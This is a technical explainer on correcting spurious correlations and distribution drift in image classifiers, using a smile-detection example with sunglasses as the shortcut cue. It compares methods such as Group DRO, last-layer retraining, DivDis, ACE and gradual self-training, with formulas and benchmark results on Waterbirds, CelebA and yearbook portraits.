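| Not smiling, with sunglasses | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.57 |

In standard training, unsmiling people in sunglasses make up 2.5% of the photos and so get 2.5% of the weight in the average loss. Here, their weight is 57% after one update, and a second would raise it to 84% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, developers use a much smaller step size, so the weights shift gradually, and the group's weight falls back as the classifier gets better at classifying it.

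Large networks can still memorise the rare photos, in which case the group weights no longer favour them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual countermeasures. Developers stop training early and use strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of photos in the group and $C$ is a constant. This compensates for small groups tending to do worse on new photos than in training. On Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

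Group DRO needs a group label for every training photo, so someone has to record who is wearing sunglasses. In one evaluation, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 92.9%.

### Retraining only the final layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, which may be unnecessary if the network already has good features for mouths. Last-layer retraining, which its inventors call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

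1. Train a classifier on all the training photos in the standard way.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and throw away the final layer.
3. Collect a small set of other photos with equally many from each group.
4. Train a new final layer on the features of these photos.

In the balanced set, sunglasses no longer predict the answer, so the new layer tends to give them little weight. The set can be small. On CelebA, it had 182 photos from each group, far fewer than the layer's 2,048 input features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* therefore adds a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It also trains the layer on ten different balanced sets and averages the resulting weights.

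Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Since a new final layer can only reweight existing features, the worst-group gains confirm that the network had already learned features of birds and hair.

A more direct test supports this. When the researchers replaced the original backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a standard Waterbirds network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94.6%. The scores for a whole picture were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the log-odds of the mouth and the sunglasses add up in the two-cue example.

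Networks don't always learn the class-defining feature this well. The researchers repeated the experiment that joined handwritten digits to cars and trucks, but this time the vehicle defined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, a new final layer could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy, but it could when the digit matched in 99% of them. A few exceptions may therefore be enough for a network to learn a difficult feature, even one it hardly uses.

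Reusing the training photos in step 3 works less well, with a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA. The network has already fitted those photos, so their features differ from those of new photos in the same group. The researchers got better results by leaving the rare groups out of the first step and saving them for training the new final layer. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.0% on CelebA and 89.9% on Waterbirds, where the balanced set had just 56 photos per group. For the smile classifier, it may also be best to save the exceptions for the final layer, provided there are at least a few dozen of each kind.

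### Doing without group labels

Labelling thousands of photos for sunglasses is tedious, and a developer may not know which accessory to label. Several methods therefore use the classifier's mistakes to find the rare photos. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first classifier briefly, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the photos the first got wrong. If the first classifier relies on sunglasses to detect smiles, it will mostly misclassify smiling people without sunglasses and unsmiling people with them. But a photo can also be hard to classify because it is blurred or mislabelled, and giving such photos more weight harms the second classifier. On CelebA, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% and an average accuracy of 88.0%.

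In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with last-layer retraining. They start with the embeddings of a small set of training photos, only 16 per class on Waterbirds. They train a final layer on these embeddings and find which photos in a separate validation set have the highest loss. Then they calculate how to change the embeddings so that a final layer trained on them would do better on those photos, and repeat these steps. The process takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

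The researchers also turned some edited embeddings back into pictures. Landbirds on land had become landbirds on water, and blond women had become blond men. The method had produced examples of the missing groups without being given any information about them.

These methods still need some group labels, because their developers choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. That set also has to contain exceptions to the usual pattern, such as landbirds on water. In the Waterbirds validation set, about half of the landbirds (466 of 933) are on water, compared with 5% in training, so it already includes the kind of photos that a real developer would lack.

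*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trained all its networks from scratch and chose settings without group labels. On Waterbirds, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 32.9%, against 32.2% for standard training. On CelebA it did worse than standard training, at 42.1% against 50.5%. Training from scratch on fewer than 5,000 photos must explain part of the drop on Waterbirds, but JTT also lost its advantage over standard training.

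### Generative classifiers

The same study proposes a classifier that needs no group labels at all. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

For photos, the study uses a diffusion model. To classify a face, it adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the photo $x$ and lets the model predict that noise, once with the label "smiling" and once with "not smiling". It repeats this with different amounts of noise $t$. If the classes are equally common, the answer is the label with the smaller average error:

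$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy photo and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction.

The argument for this design is that once an ordinary classifier can identify most smiling people by their sunglasses, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative model has to model the whole face, so it still has to learn about mouths. The researchers checked this on a set of online comments. The ordinary classifier's training signal from the common groups soon vanished, while the generative classifier's stayed about as strong as at the start.

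On Waterbirds, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with at most 32.9% for the alternatives. Its average accuracy was also the highest, at 96.8%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for a method that balances the two classes, but its average was 2.9 points lower. These figures are not comparable with those of methods that start from a pretrained network.

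Generative classifiers might not fix the smile classifier, because a perfect model of the faces in each class would include how often they wear sunglasses. Bayes' rule would then give exactly the probabilities of the two-cue example, where the sunglasses outweigh a mouth cue that is right 85% of the time. Their advantage must therefore come from how imperfect models learn from limited data. The study's experiments with artificial data are consistent with this. When the class-defining feature was very consistent, a simple generative classifier ignored the spurious cue after as few as 16 examples. When that feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both average and worst-group accuracy. A generative classifier may therefore help when the mouths in the photos are sharp, but not when they are blurred.

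The diffusion model also takes an impractical amount of computation to use, according to the researchers. It has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network in the study, and it has to process each photo many times for every class.

### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

The table compares methods that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The range for standard training comes from different studies.

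| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 75% | 31–47% | 95–96% |
| JTT | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| DaC (recombined images) | To choose settings | 92.3% | 81.9% | 91.4% |
| Generated images (2025) | To choose settings | 93.0% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | For a small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
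| Group DRO (2020) | For every training photo | 91.4% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| HSFM (2026) | To choose settings | 93.1% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

On CelebA, HSFM correctly classifies about two more of the 180 blond men in the test set than last-layer retraining does. With so few photos, the uncertainty at this accuracy is more than four percentage points either way, so the last three rows are effectively tied. Worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks has hardly improved since Group DRO. Later methods need fewer labels, but their average accuracy is slightly lower.

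Tuning matters as much as the choice of method. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* also lists results from a second evaluation, in which carefully tuned standard training reached 79.7% accuracy in the worst group on CelebA, while JTT reached only 75.6%.

As in the two-cue example, a correction on Waterbirds lowers average accuracy only while birds and backgrounds remain linked as in training. If they match as often as they did then, last-layer retraining lowers the average from 98.1% to 94.2%. But if both backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird, as in the test set, standard networks average only about 90%, and HSFM reaches 94.0%.

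### When the rare groups have only a few photos

CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, but a hospital or a small company may have only a handful of images that break the usual pattern. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods with similarly few exceptions. The "Clever Hans" in their title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They made two versions of each of four data sets, and each version had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group in these versions had eight training images and two validation images. They also used a small medical data set unaltered.

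One data set poses a problem very close to the smile classifier's. The researchers put a watermark on CelebA portraits and made it bolder on 98% of the smiling faces and fainter on 98% of the others. The uncorrected network classified 94% of the validation photos correctly, but only 7.3% of the test photos in the group where it did worst.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate the direction in the network's features that separates photos with a bold watermark from photos with a faint one. They compare photos from a single class, because otherwise the direction would also capture the difference between smiling and not smiling. P-ClArC removes the component along this direction from every photo's features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

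The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each photo until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the person's expression has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the edited photo keeps its original label and joins the training set, where it helps fill a rare group.

The table gives the average over the four groups, so each group counts equally. The first column of figures is the mean over all nine tests.

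| Method | Nine tests, group average | Smile test, group average | Smile test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 56.3% | 4.8% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 65.9% | 27.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 68.7% | 32.6% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 79.6% | 51.2% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. In the remaining test, on tissue slides from two hospitals, it did not change the average, and the researchers could not find out why. In the smile test, even the best method misclassified almost half of the images in the worst group.

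The ranking probably overstates CFKD's advantage. Bender is one of its inventors, and the set-up put the two older methods at a disadvantage. In most tests, last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 training images, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On the medical set, where it had 93 images per group, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. CFKD had a teacher that the researchers had trained on balanced data. In practice a person would do the teacher's job, judging 4,000 pictures if each of 1,000 photos had four edits. CFKD also takes the most computing.

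All the methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. It worked well only for the simplest data set, which shows coloured squares on light or dark backgrounds. In the smile test, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy marked as having a bold watermark actually had one. With these labels, RR-ClArC's group average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. The researchers got no usable labels for hair colour and gender. For sunglasses, labelling a few hundred photos by hand is probably quicker than using SpRAy, and certainly more reliable.

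Choosing the final model was just as difficult. With two validation photos in a rare group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so if a developer tries 20 settings that all produce guessing classifiers, and the results are independent, at least one is almost certain to get a perfect score. On the medical set, the setting that looked best for P-ClArC in validation scored 76.6% in testing, while another would have scored 81.1%. The problem is worst for methods with many settings, and RR-ClArC's results changed sharply with small adjustments. If there are only ten exceptions of each kind, it may be better to use a method with few settings and put the remaining effort into finding more exceptions.

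### When correcting one cue strengthens another

Each of Delzer and Bender's tests had one intended spurious cue, so the tests don't show how the methods would cope with several. A calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the smile collection has a third cue, the background, with 90% of smiling people photographed outdoors and 90% of unsmiling people indoors. The mouth cue is still right 85% of the time, and the sunglasses match the label 95% of the time. All three cues are independent given the class.

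The log-odds are 2.94 for the sunglasses, 2.20 for the background and 1.73 for the mouth. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the best rule is a majority vote. When the developer balances the collection for sunglasses, their log-odds drop to zero. The best rule is then to follow the background alone, because it outweighs the mouth.

| Photos from the original source | Before balancing | After balancing |
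|---|---|---|
| All photos | 97.4% | 90% |
| Sunglasses point to the wrong class | 76.5% | 90% |
| Background points to the wrong class | 80.8% | 0% |

After the correction, the classifier is wrong about every smiling person indoors and every unsmiling person outdoors. Previously, the sunglasses and the mouth together could outweigh a misleading background. A developer who checks only the sunglasses groups will miss these errors, because worst-group accuracy among those groups has risen from 76.5% to 90%.

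Drawing sunglasses on faces, Group DRO with labels for sunglasses, and last-layer retraining on a set balanced for sunglasses can all have this effect, because each removes the reward for using one cue but not the others. The effect is weaker if the cues occur together. For example, if most people in sunglasses are outdoors even within each class, balancing the sunglasses also partly balances the backgrounds. CFKD could in theory correct several cues at once, because it edits whatever the classifier responds to.

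The developer can balance both properties, which makes eight groups instead of four. Smiling people indoors without sunglasses are then only 0.25% of the collection, or two or three photos in a thousand, about as few as Delzer and Bender had for validation. Discarding photos until the groups are equal would leave almost nothing to train on, and new links easily arise by chance in a small collection. This seems to have happened when Delzer and Bender cut CelebA down to 1,000 portraits with fixed shares of gender and hair colour. SpRAy often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender, presumably because the background had become correlated with hair colour in the remaining photos. After each correction, the developer should repeat the counts and the tests on matched pairs for other properties, especially those previously correlated with the class.

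## Choosing between explanations when the training images fit both

Reweighting and last-layer retraining need at least some photos in which sunglasses and smiling come apart. Suppose the smile collection has none, so that every smiling person wears sunglasses and nobody else does. Two of the four groups are then empty, and extra weight does nothing for a group without photos. The weights of the other two groups don't matter either. With $w_1$ for smiling people in sunglasses and $w_2$ for unsmiling people without them, training minimises

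$$w_1 L_1(f) + w_2 L_2(f)$$

If the mouths are clearly visible, a classifier $f$ can bring both losses to zero by relying on either the mouth or the sunglasses, so the two solutions have the same total loss however the losses are weighted.

Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the training data equally well. Standard training still selects one of them, usually a simple one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data if the training environments don't differ in how the spurious cue behaves. Training images from a few very different environments can therefore be more useful than images from many similar ones.

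In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) measured the damage by deleting the exceptions from standard training sets. In their version of Waterbirds, the background always matches the bird. In one version of CelebA, lipstick perfectly predicts whether the mouth is slightly open.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds without exceptions | Open mouth, with lipstick as the cue |
|---|---|---|
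| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% |

DivDis, the paper's own method, used unlabelled photos that broke the pattern and labels for 16 of them, while the other methods had neither. The table is therefore stronger evidence that reweighting fails than that DivDis is a better algorithm.

### Training classifiers to disagree

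A developer who knows that sunglasses are the problem can draw them on unsmiling faces. The alternative is to let the unlabelled photos reveal the rival rules, which also works for cues that nobody has noticed:

1. Collect unlabelled photos from where the classifier will work, such as the airport.
2. Train two or more classifiers that all give the correct label on the labelled photos but differ on some of the unlabelled ones.
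3. Find the photos on which they disagree most, and have a person label a few.
4. Keep the classifier that agrees with the person most often.

An unsmiling guard in sunglasses would be labelled "not smiling" based on the mouth but "smiling" based on the sunglasses, so a single answer can decide between the two explanations.

The second step is the hard one, because the classifiers have to disagree by the right amount. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains one classifier normally and then trains a second to contradict it as much as possible on the unlabelled photos. But the two correct rules should agree on some photos, such as one of a smiling passenger in sunglasses.

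DivDis instead trains several final layers, or heads, on one shared feature extractor, and makes their answers on the unlabelled photos statistically independent. It does this by minimising their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer $a$ tells us about the other's answer $b$:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If each head predicts "smiling" for half the photos, two heads that always agree have a mutual information of 0.69, and so do two that always disagree. Giving both pairs the same score is sensible because even heads that always disagree may both be relying on the sunglasses. A head that relies on the mouth and one that relies on sunglasses score zero together if sunglasses are equally common on smiling and unsmiling people. If only 10% of the unlabelled photos break the training pattern, however, this correct pair scores 0.37, so DivDis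 pushes the heads to disagree more than they should.

Asking about disputed photos uses labels efficiently. On the two data sets that contained no exceptions, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four labels had better worst-group accuracy than either standard training or last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

Training one classifier and labelling the photos it is unsure of tends to fail, as Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Learning of Robust Models*. A classifier that has learned the sunglasses rule misclassifies the guard with high confidence, so it never selects his photo for labelling. It selects borderline photos that it already classifies correctly, and learns little from their labels. The researchers suggest averaging the uncertainty over each source, such as a camera or a region, and labelling photos from the sources with the highest average.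 This could also help a developer decide where to look for exceptions.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, a company that works on this problem, built a benchmark called HappyFaces that closely resembles the smile example. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations, and the mix rate is the share of them in which face and word conflict.

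The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Either could be the intended one, because the labels fit reading text as well as they fit recognising emotions. The test images contain equal numbers of all four combinations. Two copies of a word reader would average 75% (100% for the word and 50% for the expression), so only scores above 75% count. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90%, and the average score for mix rates from 0% to 30%. When the benchmark was released, Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

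Asking for exactly two classifiers builds in a human judgement about which features matter. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong of Aligned AI illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another identical one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Which of these are worth separating depends on which no longer appear together in the unlabelled images.

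### ACE

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works across a wider range of mix rates. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE makes the heads disagree on only that share of the unlabelled photos.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of "smiling" from the two heads. For a batch of $N$ unlabelled photos, ACE ranks the photos by $p_1(1-p_2)$, the probability that the first head answers "smiling" and the second "not smiling", and selects the top $k$ as set $A$. It selects set $B$ in the same way for the opposite disagreement, $(1-p_1)p_2$. In simplified form, it minimises

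$$L_{\text{labelled}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in A} -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)\big) + \sum_{i\in B} -\ln\big((1-p_1)\,p_2\big)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is the usual loss of both heads on the labelled photos and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the disagreement.

With 100 photos and a lower bound of 5% for each kind of disagreement, ACE selects five photos for each set. The disagreement is selective because the other photos add nothing to the disagreement term, so the heads can agree about them. If the guard's photo is in set $B$, with $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.9$, its loss is −ln(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.46. The loss reaches zero only when the first head is certain of "not smiling" and the second of "smiling", which makes the disagreement confident as well. DivDis does not require confidence. A head that gave every unlabelled photo a probability of 0.5 would be independent of any other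 head without offering a rival rule.

In effect, ACE gives each selected photo a different pseudo-label for each head. These labels could easily be wrong early in training, so the bound starts at zero and rises with each pass through the data.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the bounds don't exceed the true shares. For DivDis this is true at only one mix rate, which is 50% if both properties are evenly split, and for D-BAT only if every unlabelled photo is an exception. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct rules. As the researchers point out, these rules also have the lowest possible loss under standard training, because they fit the labelled photos perfectly.

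ACE was tested on six data sets without labelled exceptions, four of them image data sets, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. It beat the earlier methods when the bound was fairly close to the true mix rate and did not exceed it. On the three most realistic sets, which include Waterbirds and CelebA, ACE with a bound of 50% had about the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate. This is surprising at mix rates of 10% and 25%, where the bound is too high. The gradual increase seems to be the reason, since removing it made the results at low mix rates much worse.

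They also tried the ordinary Waterbirds set, with its 5% of exceptions:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the worst group is well within the variation between runs. The methods differ more clearly in the second head, which ACE turned into a good background classifier. The two heads then disagree mostly on photos where bird and background conflict, which makes the person's answers more informative. Last-layer retraining did far better in the worst group than any of these methods, so a developer who has labelled exceptions should probably use them to retrain the last layer instead.

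The two main limits the researchers name are that ACE is sensitive to the bound and that the true mix rate is usually unknown. They suggest training with many different bounds and choosing the highest one before the validation loss rises noticeably. This signal was very strong on artificial images but only moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA, and they set the threshold for "noticeably" knowing the test results. Setting a separate bound for each of the two kinds of disagreement can also fail when one kind is rare. In their CelebA set at a mix rate of 50%, dark-haired women make up 49% of the photos and blond men 1%, so a bound of 5% for each would be too high for blond men. They used a single combined bound there.

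The other limit is that the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. One head could base its predictions on sunglasses everywhere, while the other uses the same rule on beaches and the opposite rule in airports. Both would fit the labelled photos without having learned anything about mouths.

### How many answers a person has to give

Suppose that exactly one candidate follows the right rule and that the unlabelled photos contain every combination of the cues. If the mouths are clear and the person makes no mistakes, each answer eliminates every candidate that got the photo wrong. When each photo splits the remaining candidates in half, one answer is enough for two candidates, two for four and three for eight. It can take three answers for four candidates and seven for eight if each photo separates only one candidate from the rest.

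Mouths in real photos are sometimes blurred, so the mouth rule may not always match the person's answer. Suppose it matches on 85% of the disputed photos, independently from photo to photo. With two candidates, the developer would then choose the wrong one 15% of the time using a single answer, 6.1% using a majority of three and 2.7% using a majority of five. With four candidates, the developer can keep the total risk of a wrong choice below 5% by using five answers for one split and seven for the other. Eight candidates need three splits with seven answers each.

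Labelling random photos is less efficient, because the candidates agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues derive a number of random labels that is always enough to find the best of $N$ candidates with a risk of at most $\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between the best candidate and the runner-up. The last column of the table assumes a risk of 5% and a gap of 0.35, which is the gap when the mouth rule is right 85% of the time and its rivals are right 50% of the time. The guarantee is cautious, so fewer labels would usually be enough.

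| Candidates | Clear photos, even splits | 85% reliable, even splits | Random photos, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 72 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 83 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 95 |

DivDis ranks photos by the total difference between all pairs of heads, which favours even splits. Among four confident heads, a two-two split has four disagreeing pairs and a three-one split has only three. But the top photos may all split the heads the same way, so it is better to label a few, drop the heads that got them wrong and rank the photos again.

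### When disagreement does not lead to the right rule

Even eight candidates need only a few dozen answers at most, so the person's time is rarely the obstacle. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT under less favourable conditions. Using the paired images of digits and vehicles, they varied how often the two matched in the unlabelled set. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion of matches moved away from the one that suited it best. As the match became complete, the accuracy of both fell to chance, because no unlabelled image then separates the rules. ACE can't avoid this either. With a bound above zero, it would still force the heads to disagree about some photos, but the disagreement wouldn't separate a rule based on sunglasses from one based on mouths.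 To do that, the developer would have to find photos from elsewhere or make them.

The approach also fails if none of the candidates follows the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of candidates can disagree on at least half of the images even if none does better than guessing. In practice, the network's design and pretraining largely determine which rules the candidates learn. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and training up to five candidates instead of two did not recover the loss. On the version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training images, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy with its second-best network stayed at 57.1% however many candidates were trained.

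More candidates help somewhat when there are more cues to find. Lee and colleagues made each image from four small pictures, all of which predicted the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy for house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. For the hardest picture, a photo of an object, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, although a network trained directly on that task reached 68.7%. If a slight smile is the hardest cue in the photos, it could also be missing from the candidates.

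Gains can also be small when the cue arises naturally. On chest X-rays where drains indicate a collapsed lung, DivDis raised the detection score for cases without a drain only from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The person's answers may not show that the right rule is missing from the candidates. When two candidates disagree on a photo, one of them is always right, so the better one matches at least half of the answers. If both perform at chance, the better one will still match about 60% of 16 answers on average. A score of 10 out of 16 is therefore about what chance would produce, and even a clear winner needs to be tested on newly labelled photos from all four groups.

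## Updating a classifier as appearances change

Testing a classifier on newly labelled photos measures how well it works on appearances at the time the photos were taken, but fashions change afterwards. American school yearbooks record a century of these changes, because they kept the same kind of portrait while students' hair, clothes and glasses changed. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) collected 37,921 of these front-facing portraits from 1905 to 2013.

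A program that searched for the women's styles most typical of each decade found finger waves in the 1930s, pin curls in the 1940s, "winged" flips and distinctive glasses in the 1960s, Afros and long hair in the 1970s, and perms in the 1980s. A network given only a woman's face and hair estimated the year of her portrait with a median error of four years. Smiles, measured by how far the corners of the mouth turned up, grew rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s, and women smiled more than men throughout.

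Researchers mostly use these portraits to train classifiers that tell men from women. Hair length, glasses and smiles can help these classifiers in one decade and mislead them in another.

### What later fashions cost

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured the loss for 21 models. They divided the portraits into 104 one-year slices, trained each model on everything up to a given year, and tested it on every year separately. They repeated this for every cutoff year, which gives a grid they call a temporal drift matrix:

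$$M_{ij} = \text{accuracy on year } j \text{ after training on all years up to } i$$

Entries with $j = i$ are accuracies on held-out photos from the last training year, and entries with $j > i$ are accuracies on photos from later years. The decay is the number of percentage points a model loses on later years, calculated as the average of the $j = i$ entries minus the average of the $j > i$ entries.

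Twelve models were trained only on the portraits, and the other nine were frozen backbones with a new final layer. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing each model's drop in accuracy by its accuracy above 50%, because guessing gets half the portraits right.

| Model | Last training year | Later years | Points lost | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 13.7 | 32% |
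| ConvNeXt, frozen | 80% | 71% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 66% | 58% | 7.9 | 50% |
| Small network without pattern detectors | 69% | 62% | 7.1 | 37% |

The frozen backbones lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, fewer than the convolutional networks. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to pretrained features being coarser and more stable, whereas the features that best separate the classes in one period are also the most specific to that period. The last column makes this explanation less convincing. A model that starts at 66% can lose only 16 points before it is guessing. The frozen backbones lost 31% to 50% of their accuracy above chance, compared with about a third for the convolutional networks. The frozen backbones were also less accurate on the later years. The portraits were only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have put backbones trained on larger images at a disadvantage.

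Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the training cutoff. With training up to 1944, the frozen backbones lost 21.4 points and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. With training up to 1978, both did better on later years than on 1978, so some years must be easier. These results don't suggest that a frozen backbone protects a classifier from changing fashions.

Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that the study did not isolate the cues that caused the losses. Heatmaps for a convolutional network became concentrated on the eyes when its training photos ran to 1970 instead of 1950. The network may have responded to glasses, make-up, eyebrows or the sharpness of the print. Measuring how many of the 14 points are due to accessories would require edited pairs of photos that differ only in the glasses.

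New labels are the most reliable remedy. Convolutional networks trained on all portraits up to 2012 classified 96.4% of the 2013 portraits correctly. A developer who can afford to label a few thousand photos every year should probably do so and retrain the classifier. The methods below are for developers who have many new photos but no labels.

### Gradual self-training

A classifier can label new photos itself and then be trained on those labels, which are called pseudo-labels. This process, called self-training, can help even though the classifier learns from its own answers, provided that most of the answers are right and the new photos show what people look like now.

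Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed doing this in small steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled photos from the oldest period.
2. Let it label the photos from the next period, and discard the 10% it is least confident about.
3. Train the classifier on the remaining photos with these pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later period, always using the newest classifier to assign the labels.

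In symbols, if $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights after the previous period and $S_t$ for the unlabelled photos of the current one, the new weights are

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{x \in S_t} L\big(f_\theta(x),\ \hat y_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

where $\hat y_{t-1}(x)$ is the class that the previous classifier chose for photo $x$.

A made-up example shows why small steps help. Suppose a classifier tells men from women by hair length alone. All men score −1, all women score +1, and the boundary is at 0. Hair then gets longer, raising everyone's score by 0.5 per decade. After four decades the men are at +1 and the women at +3, so the old classifier labels everyone a woman. Self-training on these photos is useless because every pseudo-label is "woman".

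After only one decade, however, the men are at −0.5 and the women at +1.5, so the old boundary still labels everyone correctly. Retraining moves the boundary to the middle of the gap, at 0.5. Repeating this each decade brings it to 2 after four decades, midway between the two groups. The method works as long as each step is smaller than the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest person, which is 1 here. If hair lengthened by 1.5 in one step, the men would land on the wrong side of the boundary and get the wrong pseudo-labels.

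Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for classifiers that use a weighted sum of features, with a loss between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin, $\rho$ is the furthest any photo has to move to turn one period's photos into the next period's, and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any such classifier could reach on the new photos. The last term, $\varepsilon_n$, shrinks as the number of photos grows. The guarantee holds only if $\rho$ is smaller than $\gamma$ and the share of each class stays the same.

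The guarantee is weak over many steps. If each shift is half the margin, the factor in front of the old loss is 4, so a loss of 0.01 could grow to 0.64 in three steps. Even tiny shifts leave a factor of 2. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so the problem isn't just a loose proof. Results on real portraits were much better.

The main experiment used labels only for the 2,000 oldest portraits, taken up to 1935. The next 14,000, up to 1969, served as unlabelled intermediate steps, and the following 2,000, from 1969 to 1973, were the test set. Another experiment made the same comparison on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees.

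| Method | Portraits, 1969–1973 | Digits rotated 55–60° |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the newest images only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% | 88% |

The original classifier was right on 98% of held-out portraits from its own period. Its accuracy fell by 23 points on later portraits, and gradual self-training recovered 9 of those points. Training directly on the newest portraits recovered only 2, although that method had fewer photos to learn from. Training on all the unlabelled portraits at once removed this disadvantage but was still 5 points less accurate than the gradual method, so the order of the photos clearly matters.

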